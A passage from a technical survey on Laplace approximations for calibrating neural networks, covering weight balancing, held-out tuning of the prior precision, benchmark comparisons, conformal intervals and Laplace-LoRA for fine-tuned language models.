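To measure the effect, they trained a small network on FashionMNIST and made 20 randomly rescaled copies, all computing the same function. With a diagonal Laplace approximation, the largest λ was 4.14 times the smallest, and some class probabilities differed by up to 26 percentage points between copies. After balancing, all the copies gave the same λ and the same predictions.

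Balancing also helped a convolutional network that nobody had rescaled. With K-FAC on CIFAR-10, the NLL fell from 0.877 to 0.734 and the ECE from 24.8 to 13.0 per cent. The network was still badly underconfident, with an average confidence of 64 per cent and an accuracy of 77 per cent, which suggests that λ was still too small. Pal and Rai use the norm of the trained weights in the marginal likelihood, so the correction by Antorán and colleagues might also help.

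Balancing doesn't apply to whole networks with normalisation layers, but Pal and Rai could use it for last-layer Laplace approximations of residual networks. It made almost no difference because the trained weights were already close to balanced. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, last-layer Laplace lowered the NLL from 0.880 to 0.759 with or without balancing. Random rescaling raised it to 1.036, worse than using no Laplace approximation.

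Repeating the same training procedure is unlikely to produce such extreme rescaling. Across 20 independently trained FashionMNIST networks, the standard deviation of log λ was 0.016, compared with 0.356 across the rescaled copies. The problem is more relevant to networks trained in different ways, and the CIFAR-10 result shows that ordinary training can also produce an unfavourable scale. The diagonal g-prior would also remove this dependence, because its precision scales with the curvature of each weight.

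### Curvature from a few examples

One can estimate curvature from a sample of the training data, but the posterior should still reflect all the data. If the sample contains $n$ of the $N$ training examples, the summed curvature must be multiplied by $N/n$. With 500 of 50,000 images, the factor is 100, and leaving it out would make the standard deviation up to ten times too large. Van de Ven obtained good results with 500 examples, but he tuned the penalty strength, so his results don't test this factor.

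Data augmentation makes the number of examples $N$ ambiguous, because altered copies of an image are not independent. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* multiplied the likelihood by five on augmented images, following a convention from earlier work.

Multiplying the GGN by $N/n$ can't recover directions that the sample missed. With $C$ classes, each example's term in the GGN has rank at most $C-1$, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. The GGN from $n$ examples therefore has rank at most $n(C-1)$. If a fine-tuned language model has four million trainable weights, 100 multiple-choice questions with four options constrain at most 300 directions, and at least 3,999,700 keep the full prior variance $1/\lambda$. If each question's term is estimated from a single sampled label, the limit falls to 100 directions.

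The rank also limits how large a λ we can get by maximizing the marginal likelihood. The sum in the formula for λ can't exceed the number of constrained directions, so in this example λ must be below 300 divided by the squared norm of the weights. If the squared norm is 100, λ must be below 3, however well the data determine those directions.

K-FAC can exceed this limit. In one layer, its input factor can have rank 100 and its gradient factor rank 300, so their Kronecker product can have rank 30,000 if the layer is wide enough. The rank can be higher still for text, where each token provides its own input vector. The extra directions arise because K-FAC pairs the inputs from one question with the gradients from another, as in the earlier example with two inputs and two outputs. They narrow the posterior directly, and they can also increase the sum in the formula for λ, which would narrow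 it further. A diagonal approximation can exceed the limit too, because it assigns curvature to each weight separately.

### Tuning on a small held-out set

A λ chosen on a small held-out set is noisy. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its measured accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}=0.04$, or 4 percentage points.

An idealised two-class model shows how this affects λ. Every prediction has a MAP logit of 4, which means 98 per cent confidence, but only 80 per cent are correct. The logit variance is $2/\lambda$, as it was for the unfamiliar input in the example of two correlated weights. Because all the predictions have the same confidence, the held-out NLL is lowest when that confidence equals the held-out accuracy. According to the probit formula, the correct λ is 0.107. The following ranges cover two standard errors on either side of the true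 accuracy:

| Held-out examples | Measured accuracy | Chosen λ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72–88% | 0.046–0.26 |
| 1,000 | 77.5–82.5% | 0.083–0.14 |
| 10,000 | 79.2–80.8% | 0.099–0.12 |

With 100 examples, the largest λ in the range is more than five times the smallest. This may matter less than it seems, because the original network is so overconfident that even a poor estimate of λ achieves most of the improvement. The network's expected NLL on new data is 0.82. The best λ reduces it to 0.50, and the values at the two ends of the range reduce it to 0.52 and 0.53.

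The noise matters more when a network is already close to calibrated. In this model, choosing λ from $n$ held-out examples adds about $1/(2n)$ to the expected NLL, or 0.005 for 100 examples. An error of about 4 points in the network's confidence adds the same amount, so tuning on 100 examples is likely to help only if the error is larger than that. Temperature scaling has the same limitation because it also fits one number to the held-out data.

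ECE is an even less reliable guide with so few examples. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions, split evenly into ten bins with a true accuracy of about 80 per cent in each, chance alone gives an average ECE of about 10 per cent. The software by Weber and colleagues lets users tune λ for ECE in classification, but NLL is a safer choice on a small set.

These calculations leave out much of what happens in a real network, where confidence varies between inputs and λ affects some predictions more than others. Lotfi and colleagues varied the amount of training data, but they used it to rank six image classifiers, not to tune λ. Marginal likelihood correlated positively with test log-likelihood for small datasets and negatively for larger ones, while conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively at every size they tested.

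Setting aside 100 examples also uses up much of the data when there are only a few hundred. The marginal likelihood doesn't require held-out examples, but the bias that Lotfi and colleagues describe may be greatest on small datasets. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, networks trained with the paper's method matched or beat Bayesian predictions tuned by cross-validation on six of eight regression datasets. But on the smallest dataset, on the resistance of sailing yachts, the NLL was 1.48 with K-FAC and 5.89 with the full GGN, compared with 1.01 for a cross-validated Laplace approximation. The choice between held-out data and the marginal likelihood also arises in fine-tuning language models, where Laplace-LoRA has used a validation split and the Bayesian Adaptation Gym has tested small training sets.

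## Calibration of image, text and tabular models

Anyone fitting a Laplace approximation must choose which weights to treat as uncertain, how to store the curvature, how to set λ and how to turn the Gaussian into predicted probabilities. Daxberger and colleagues compared most combinations of these choices in 2021, then tested two of the best against ensembles and other Bayesian methods. Their study was the standard reference at the time, and researchers still use its software.

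### The recommended default

Daxberger and colleagues compared the variants on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Among approximations fitted after training, letting only the last layer vary usually worked better than letting all the weights vary, because it caused less underfitting. Adjusting λ during training worked reliably only when all the weights varied. It improved results on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, where good training settings were unknown, but with augmentation it only matched a well-trained network with a Laplace approximation added afterwards. For the last layer, the probit formula gave the best balance of quality and speed, while the Laplace bridge was equally fast but usually worse.

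They therefore recommend fitting a last-layer K-FAC approximation with the GGN after training, choosing λ by marginal likelihood, and computing predictions with the probit formula. This method suits any network that ends in a linear layer.

One comparison behind their advice against the diagonal form used a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST and averaged the results over three training runs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a more uncertain prediction than a randomly chosen familiar one. The unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, letters and Japanese characters.

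| Curvature | Test NLL | Accuracy | AUROC | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.302 | 89.4% | 83.2% | 29.5 s |
| K-FAC | 0.282 | 89.9% | 83.6% | 30.6 s |
| Full GGN | 0.285 | 89.8% | 87.6% | 62.8 s |

K-FAC matched the full matrix on NLL and took only slightly longer than the diagonal. But it was no better than the diagonal at detecting unfamiliar images, and the full matrix was 4 points better than both. The experiment also adjusted λ during training, so the form of the curvature affected the trained weights as well as the predictions. The evidence against the diagonal is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming, especially since Lee and colleagues found almost no difference on ImageNet after extensive tuning.

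### Corrupted images and the cost of an ensemble

The main comparison used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. Daxberger and colleagues tested their default Laplace approximation and a second variant, which had been the most robust to unfamiliar data in the earlier comparison. Both cover only the last layer, but the second uses the full empirical Fisher instead of K-FAC. They compared these with an ensemble of five networks, SWAG, variational Bayes (which learns a mean and variance for each weight during training) and a method that collects sampled weights from a noisy training run.

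On ordinary test images, the default had the lowest ECE and matched the MAP network's accuracy. On rotated digits and distorted CIFAR-10 images, all the Bayesian methods and the ensemble were much better calibrated than the MAP network. The robust variant was the best calibrated on these images, ahead of the ensemble, but its calibration on ordinary images was slightly worse. A wider Gaussian should produce this trade-off because it lowers confidence. Networks make more mistakes on distorted images, so lower confidence suits those images even if it is too low for clean ones.

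The test did not include temperature scaling. A higher temperature also lowers confidence, so the result doesn't show that the improvement required uncertainty about the weights.

The savings over an ensemble are clearer. These are the memory requirements for the CIFAR-10 network:

| Method | Memory |
|---|---|
| MAP network | 11 MB |
| Default last-layer Laplace | 12 MB |
| Variational Bayes | 22 MB |
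| Ensemble of five | 55 MB |
| Sampled weights from a noisy training run | 132 MB |
| SWAG | 440 MB |

Ensembles, variational Bayes and sampling took two to five times as long as the MAP network. The default added almost no time, because the probit formula needs only one pass through the network. Drawing random logits instead of using the formula made predictions about 20 per cent slower. The robust variant needs more memory than the default because it stores a full covariance matrix for the last layer. That layer has 2,570 weights including biases, so the matrix takes about 26 megabytes, more than twice as much as the network itself.

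### Lower confidence without better detection

Daxberger and colleagues also gave the CIFAR-10 networks images of house numbers, scenes and the objects in CIFAR-100. The averages over these three unfamiliar datasets were:

| Method | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Default Laplace | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Robust Laplace variant | 55.7% | 92.4% |
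| Ensemble of five | 65.4% | 94.0% |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 91.3% |
| Variational Bayes | 58.8% | 88.7% |

The robust variant lowered confidence by 20 points but raised the AUROC by only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Variational Bayes had the second-lowest confidence and the worst AUROC. On MNIST, both Laplace variants had slightly lower AUROCs than the MAP network (96.2 and 96.4 per cent, compared with 96.5).

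Lower confidence doesn't improve the AUROC by itself, because the AUROC depends only on how the images rank. Suppose a two-class network gives three familiar images logits of 5, 4 and 2, and two unfamiliar images logits of 3 and 1. There are six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, and the familiar image has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 83 per cent. The probit formula gives the following results for two different patterns of logit variance:

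| Logit variance | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (MAP network) | 84% | 83% |
| 16 for every image | 67% | 83% |
| 16 for unfamiliar images, 0 for familiar ones | 67% | 100% |

Both patterns reduce confidence on the unfamiliar images by the same amount. But using the same variance for every image shrinks all the logits by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Detection improves only if the variance is larger for the unfamiliar images, in particular those the network classifies confidently.

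The CIFAR-10 results look much more like the second row than the third. Last-layer Laplace can't separate images that share features, whereas an ensemble computes several sets of features. The ensemble's advantage was largest on house numbers, where its AUROC was 95.4 per cent, compared with 92.0 for the default Laplace approximation and 91.8 for the MAP network.

For detecting unfamiliar inputs, Gillis and Trappenberg give top ratings to several methods that use a single network rather than an ensemble and measure how far an input's features lie from those seen in training.

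### Shifts between hospitals, countries and users

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that a deployed model meets. WILDS is a collection of datasets in which the test data come from different places, times or people than the training data. Daxberger and colleagues used five of them:

| Dataset | Task | Source of the shift | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in tissue images | Different hospitals | DenseNet-121 |
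| FMoW | Classify land use in satellite images | Different regions and years | DenseNet-121 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | Different demographic groups | DistilBERT |
| Amazon | Classify the sentiment of product reviews | Different reviewers | DistilBERT |
| PovertyMap | Predict household wealth from satellite images | Different countries | ResNet-18 |

A Laplace approximation was fitted to the last layer of networks that the creators of WILDS had already trained. The last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, is also linear, so the same method worked for text. Both λ and the temperature for temperature scaling were chosen by minimising NLL on validation data without the distribution shift.

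The Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than the MAP network and competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on the shifted data. This is good evidence that the method works beyond small image benchmarks, but not evidence that it is better than temperature scaling, even under shift, where uncertainty about the weights should help most.

The comparison with ensembles is also hard to interpret. Daxberger and colleagues assembled each ensemble from networks that other researchers had trained with different methods, so some members were less accurate than others. Their Laplace approximation also differed from the recommended default. It used a full covariance on every dataset except FMoW, 10,000 random draws of the logits instead of the probit formula, and validation data instead of the marginal likelihood.

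### Less favourable comparisons from 2026

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that a last-layer Laplace approximation did badly on SmolVLA, a model with 550 million weights that controls robots from images and written instructions. The study computed an uncertainty score from the disagreement between two models and tested whether the score was higher on tasks where the robot succeeded less often. The relationship was much stronger for two separately trained models than for one trained model paired with a sample from its Laplace posterior.

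The ensemble was also faster to train. Fitting the Laplace approximation took about five hours for each trained model on a high-end consumer graphics card, which is hard to reconcile with the negligible overhead that Daxberger and colleagues measured on small classifiers. However, the study used the diagonal form with only one sample and measured how well the scores ranked the tasks, so it doesn't show how a last-layer K-FAC approximation would affect the calibration of probabilities.

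In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) propose another method for networks that are already trained. They train a small additional network to rescale the logits, much like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. They use the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities.

The baselines included last-layer K-FAC Laplace and an ensemble of three. The new method had the best average scores both for identifying reliable predictions on familiar data and for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and it added almost no computation at prediction time. Both scores measure ranking, where last-layer Laplace was weakest in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The method needs labelled examples to train the additional network, while a Laplace approximation tuned by marginal likelihood needs no held-out labels.

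### Regression by refitting

In regression, a model is calibrated if its 95 per cent intervals contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time, and likewise at other levels. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) approximates the distribution of the answer without first sampling weights. The method pairs a new input $x$ with a candidate answer $y$, such as the network's own prediction, adds the pair to the training data and refits the network. It gives the candidate a higher probability the less the fit changes.

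This follows from the marginal likelihood. The probability of $y$ given the training data is the marginal likelihood with the extra example divided by the marginal likelihood without it. Applying the Laplace approximation to both gives

$$\log p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx \mathcal L(\theta_{\text{MAP}})-\mathcal L_+(\theta_+)-\frac12\log\frac{|H_+|}{|H|},$$

where $\mathcal L_+$ is the regularised loss with the extra example, $\theta_+$ is its minimum and $H_+$ is the Hessian there.

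Refitting for every prediction is slow, so Rodemann and colleagues also offer a shortcut that keeps the original weights and updates only the loss and the curvature. It makes the intervals too narrow, mainly for inputs where uncertainty about the weights matters most. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, the output variance for the unfamiliar input (1, −1) is 2 and the noise variance is 1, so answers should have a variance of 3. With the weights held fixed, the curvature term is the same for every $y$, so the resulting distribution has only the noise variance of 1. Its 95 per cent interval would contain the answer about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the familiar input (1, 1).

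The same problem appeared on simulated data, a sine curve whose noise varies with the input. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value. The first two rows use the full curvature matrix, although its form made no difference to classical Laplace or the shortcut:

| Method | 95% intervals | 75% intervals | 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Laplace | 100% | 92% | 68% |
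| Refitting | 92% | 76% | 56% |
| Shortcut | 76% | 60% | 56% |
| Flexible variational inference | 92% | 80% | 64% |
| Long simulation of the posterior | 88% | 76% | 68% |

Refitting came closest overall, but all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests there were only 25 test points. In that case, the standard error for a 75 per cent interval would be about 9 percentage points, and most of the differences would be small by comparison.

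Rodemann and colleagues then used eight public datasets, comparing their methods only with classical Laplace. Both new methods had a better NLL on seven of the eight. Five of the datasets show the range of results:

| Dataset | 50% intervals: classical | Refitting | Shortcut | NLL: classical | Refitting | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy of cars | 95% | 75% | 70% | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
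| Concrete strength | 98% | 82% | 72% | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Bike sharing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Property prices | 87% | 80% | 51% | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Liver disorders | 43% | 29% | 16% | 1.68 | 2.74 | 5.94 |

The classical approximation was far too cautious on most datasets, probably because it assumed too much noise. Rodemann and colleagues rescaled every target to have a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian with that standard deviation, centred on the correct answer, has an NLL of 0.92. The classical method scored 0.92 on the bike-sharing data, and six of its other scores are between 0.97 and 1.06. It therefore seems to have assumed about as much noise as the spread of the targets. Estimating the noise properly could remove much of its disadvantage without refitting.

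The new methods failed on the liver data, where the features predict the target poorly. The shortcut's 95 per cent intervals contained only 49 per cent of the true values, compared with 74 per cent for refitting and 91 per cent for classical Laplace. Some test sets were also tiny. The smallest, on daily orders at a logistics company, seems to have had 12 examples.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

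A Laplace posterior guarantees correct coverage only if the noise model, the prior and the Gaussian approximation are all adequate. Conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's intervals using held-out examples, doesn't require any of these assumptions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, combine it with a last-layer Laplace approximation:

1. Train a network that outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a noise variance $h^2(x)$, then fit a Laplace approximation to its last layer.
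2. For each of $n$ held-out examples, divide the absolute error by $\sqrt{v(x)}$, where $v(x)$ is the predicted variance.
3. Sort these scores. For 90 per cent intervals, let $q$ be the score in position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. For a new input, use the interval $\mu(x)\pm q\sqrt{v(x)}$.

With 99 held-out examples, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If the new example and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than $q$. This guarantee holds even if $v(x)$ is completely wrong, but a shift such as a move to a new hospital can break exchangeability.

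The guarantee is also only an average over inputs. If nine-tenths of the inputs are easy and one-tenth are hard, intervals that always contain the answer for the easy inputs and never for the hard ones still have 90 per cent coverage. A good estimate of $v(x)$ reduces this problem by making the intervals wider where errors are likely to be larger. Kim and colleagues use

$$v(x)=h^2(x)+\phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(x),\qquad \Sigma=\left(\lambda I+\sum_{n}\frac{\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^{\top}}{h^2(x_n)}\right)^{-1},$$

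where $\phi(x)$ holds the last layer's inputs and the sum is over the training data. Noisy training examples therefore contribute less to the precision. In the example of two correlated weights, adding the noise variance of 1 gives totals of 1.105 and 3, so the interval for the unfamiliar input is 65 per cent wider than the one for the familiar input.

Doubling $v(x)$ everywhere would leave the intervals unchanged, because $q$ would shrink to compensate. Conformal calibration would therefore correct the classical method's uniformly wide intervals in the refitting study. The Laplace approximation affects only how the interval width varies between inputs.

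The first version of *CLAPS*, from December 2025, assumed constant noise. Kim and colleagues compared it on four datasets with four other kinds of conformal interval, aiming for 90 per cent coverage. One kind had the same width for every input, one used a learned noise level and one used predicted quantiles. The fourth favours reliability over narrowness. Its coverage was 93 to 95 per cent, and its intervals were the widest on every dataset. The other methods, including the Laplace version, achieved between 89 and 92 per cent, with these average widths:

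| Dataset | Constant width | Learned noise | Quantiles | Laplace | Share of variance from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 9.07 | 11.68 | 10.89 | 8.04 | 5–11% |
| Robot arm | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1–3% |
| Protein structure | 13.81 | 12.85 | 14.03 | 13.82 | 0.2–0.9% |
| Song release year | 27.38 | 22.96 | 23.06 | 27.38 | 0.02–0.09% |

The last column gives the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of inputs. On the song data, the largest dataset, almost no uncertainty about the weights remained, so the Laplace intervals were no narrower than constant-width intervals. Learning the noise level made the intervals 16 per cent narrower.

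The 11 per cent improvement on the airfoil data probably had little to do with the Laplace variance. Intervals at the 90th percentile of that variance were only about 3 per cent wider than those at the 10th, and the predicted variance had almost no correlation with the size of the errors. The network's average error was lower, at 1.75 compared with 1.91, which could explain most of the difference in interval width.

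The revised version adds the learned noise level and makes a cleaner comparison, using the same trained network with and without the Laplace term. Kim and colleagues found coverage close to 90 per cent over 20 random splits of each real dataset, and they describe the reduction in width from the Laplace term as modest. They expect the term to matter most where some regions of the input space have much less training data than others.

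## Calibration of fine-tuned language models

DistilBERT, the language model that Daxberger and colleagues tested, has only 66 million weights. Models with billions of weights are too large for most curvature estimates, but people usually fine-tune them by training a small set of added weights, and can fit a Laplace approximation to those weights alone. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that large pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated but often become overconfident after fine-tuning on small datasets.

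Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it. For an input $a$, the layer computes

$$h = W_0a + BAa.$$

With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns. Together they have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

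### Fitting Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues call their method Laplace-LoRA. They applied it to Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, and put adapters on the query and value matrices of each attention layer and on the output layer. This gave roughly six million trainable weights, still far too many for a full covariance matrix. The procedure is:

1. Fine-tune the adapters in the usual way.
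2. Treat $A$ and $B$ as two separate linear layers and collect the K-FAC factors for each.
3. Store the small factor in full and the large one in low-rank form.
4. Choose λ by maximising the marginal likelihood or, if there is a validation set, by minimising its NLL.
5. For each new question, compute the gradient of every answer's logit with respect to the adapter weights. The linearised network then gives a Gaussian over the logits.
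6. Average the softmax over random draws from this Gaussian.

The third step is necessary because the adapters are thin. For $A$, the gradient factor is an 8 × 8 matrix, but the input factor is 4,096 × 4,096 and has 512 times as many entries as $A$. For $B$, the sizes are reversed. Yang and colleagues approximate the large factor by $UU^{\top}$, where $U$ has only about ten columns. Their algorithm appends each new activation or gradient vector to $U$, finds the main directions of the result with a singular value decomposition, and drops the weakest. This way it stores 40,960 numbers instead of 16.8 million and never builds the large matrix.

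Dropping directions at each step can lose curvature that would have added up over many steps. Suppose $U$ keeps one column, the first vector has length 2, and the next 100 vectors have length 1 and all point in a second, perpendicular direction. The true factor has a curvature of 4 in the first direction and 100 in the second. But the algorithm discards each new vector because it is shorter than the stored one, and so ends with curvatures of 4 and 0. Keeping more columns, or adding several vectors at once, reduces this risk.

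The program adds λ exactly instead of damping each factor. Write the small factor as $LL^{\top}$, and let $J_i$ be the gradient of logit $i$ with respect to one adapter matrix, arranged with 4,096 rows and 8 columns. The Woodbury identity gives that matrix's contribution to the covariance between logits $i$ and $j$:

$$\Lambda_{ij}=\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(J_i^{\top}J_j)-\frac1{\lambda^2}\,u_i^{\top}M^{-1}u_j,$$

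$$u_i=\mathrm{vec}(U^{\top}J_iL),\qquad M=I+\frac1\lambda\,(L^{\top}L\otimes U^{\top}U).$$

The first term is the covariance under the prior alone, and the second is the reduction due to the data. Because $U$ has ten columns, the data can constrain at most 80 of the 32,768 directions in each adapter matrix. All the others keep the prior variance $1/\lambda$, so the predictions depend heavily on $\lambda$.

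Yang and colleagues fine-tuned without weight decay, so the trained weights are not the MAP estimate for the λ chosen afterwards. The paper's pseudocode also mislabels the precision matrix $F+\lambda I$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, as the covariance. Implementing the pseudocode as written reverses the sign of the log-determinant in the marginal likelihood.

In the last step, drawing correlated logits usually worked better than the probit formula or the Laplace bridge, both of which ignore the correlations.

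### Results on Llama2-7B

The tests used six sets of commonsense questions with two or four possible answers. The model's probabilities came from its next-token logits for the answer labels, such as A, B, C and D. The table shows ECE after 5,000 training steps, with λ chosen by marginal likelihood:

| Dataset | Training examples | Fine-tuned model | Ensemble of three | Laplace, output layer only | Laplace, diagonal | Laplace, K-FAC |
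|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 640 | 31.2% | 24.7% | 22.8% | 11.6% | 2.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 31.0% | 21.9% | 18.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 13.4% | 9.9% | 11.6% | 16.6% | 5.4% |
| Winogrande-medium | 2,558 | 23.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 16.1% | 13.3% | 15.8% | 17.2% | 6.4% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 2.1% |

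On Winogrande-small, Laplace-LoRA reduced the NLL from 3.15 to 0.60 while accuracy stayed at about 67 per cent. Each question has two possible answers, so assigning them even odds gives an NLL of 0.69. The fine-tuned model's original probabilities were much worse than that. It had been trained on the 640 examples about 31 times. The improvement was much smaller on BoolQ, which has the most training data. There, averaging the last three saved versions of the model gave a slightly better NLL than Laplace-LoRA (0.33 compared with 0.34).

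Restricting the uncertainty to the output layer helped much less. This setup, including its use of the marginal likelihood, was close to the default that Daxberger and colleagues recommend for image classifiers. Yang and colleagues found that almost all of the variance of the logits came from the earlier layers.

Setting aside a fifth of the training data for validation made a comparison with temperature scaling possible. For each dataset, they used the saved version of the model with the highest validation accuracy:

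| Dataset | ECE: fine-tuned | Temperature scaling | Output layer only | K-FAC, all adapters | NLL: temperature scaling | K-FAC, all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 30.8% | 12.8% | 11.6% | 7.8% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1% | 4.6% | 5.6% | 7.5% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Winogrande-medium | 24.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
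| OpenBookQA | 9.8% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 7.4% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA had lower NLL than temperature scaling on every dataset, but only by 0.01 to 0.05, and temperature scaling had lower ECE on ARC-Challenge. The form of the curvature mattered much less in this setting. With λ chosen on validation data, the diagonal form's NLL was within 0.01 of K-FAC's on all six datasets. Lee and colleagues similarly found on ImageNet that tuning made up for a cruder curvature matrix.

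The marginal likelihood may still be useful when data are very scarce. On Winogrande-small, Laplace-LoRA had an NLL of 0.60 when it trained on all the data and used the marginal likelihood, and 0.66 when a fifth of the data, only 128 examples, was held out for validation. On four of the other five datasets, the version with a validation set had the better NLL. These comparisons also involve different saved versions of the model, so they don't isolate the choice of λ.

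Laplace-LoRA should do better than temperature scaling on unfamiliar questions, because temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input. Yang and colleagues tested this by training on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and testing on other subjects. With λ and the temperature both chosen on validation data, ECE on the two ARC datasets was 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Laplace-LoRA, compared with 9.4 and 6.3 per cent for temperature scaling. On harder questions about law and health, the two methods were about equally poorly calibrated. On law, ECE was 23.9 per cent for Laplace-LoRA and 22.7 per cent for temperature scaling, while Laplace-LoRA restricted to the output layer did better, at 15.7 per cent.

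### Variational adapters

Variational methods repeatedly sample weights during fine-tuning, measure the loss, and adjust the mean and variance of the weight distribution, with a penalty for moving too far from the prior. BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) does this for every entry of $A$.

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, proposed a much smaller version called ScalaBL. It inserts a vector $s$ between the two thin matrices, making the adapter $B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$, and learns a mean and a variance for each entry of $s$. On Qwen2.5-7B, this adds 912 numbers to the 3.8 million adapter weights, while BLoB adds about 1.6 million.

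They compared both methods with the official Laplace-LoRA code, averaging over eight training runs:

| Dataset | ECE: fine-tuned | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL | NLL: fine-tuned | Laplace | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 20.1% | 13.3% | 7.9% | 8.9% | 1.94 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.1% | 37.9% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.2% | 33.8% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
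| Winogrande-medium | 16.1% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 1.20 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.4% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| BoolQ | 3.8% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE on OpenBookQA and BoolQ but made calibration far worse on both ARC datasets. BLoB had a lower NLL than Laplace-LoRA on all six datasets.

Other methods model uncertainty even more simply. Like Laplace-LoRA, training-free Bayesianization starts from a trained adapter, but it uses a single noise scale for the whole model. It searches for the largest scale that barely changes performance on a reference dataset. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, train $A$ and $B$ as ordinary weights without uncertainty and jointly learn the probability that each of the adapter's ranks is active. They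 average each prediction over several random patterns of active ranks.

### The Bayesian Adaptation Gym

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on newer models, mainly Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The same group developed ScalaBL, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the benchmark's code is public.

They argue that most of the earlier datasets are poor tests of fine-tuning because newer models can already answer the questions. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent on ARC-Challenge, compared with 51 to 76 per cent on Winogrande-small. When a model has little left to learn, a Bayesian adapter mostly just recalibrates it, and uses a lot of computation to do so. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and training-free Bayesianization at every model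 size.

Winogrande comes in nested training sets of different sizes, which makes it possible to measure the effect of more data. These are the NLLs for the 8-billion-weight model:

| Training examples | Fine-tuned | Temperature scaling | Laplace | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 640 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2,558 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 10,234 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

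Every method improved greatly on the model fine-tuned on 160 examples but very little on the one fine-tuned on 10,234, where Laplace-LoRA had the best NLL. The comparison favours temperature scaling on the smallest training sets, because temperature scaling used a validation set of 30,164 labelled questions, which someone with only 160 labelled examples would not have.

The Gym also includes questions about images. On SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, Laplace-LoRA lowered the NLL of an 8-billion-weight vision model from 0.98 to 0.32, while temperature scaling reached 0.27. On MathVerse, which tests mathematical reasoning about diagrams, Laplace-LoRA had a slightly lower NLL than temperature scaling (1.11 compared with 1.14). When Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to the medical scans, the Bayesian methods, including Laplace-LoRA, were much less certain about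 their wrong answers than the fine-tuned model, and temperature scaling was again competitive.

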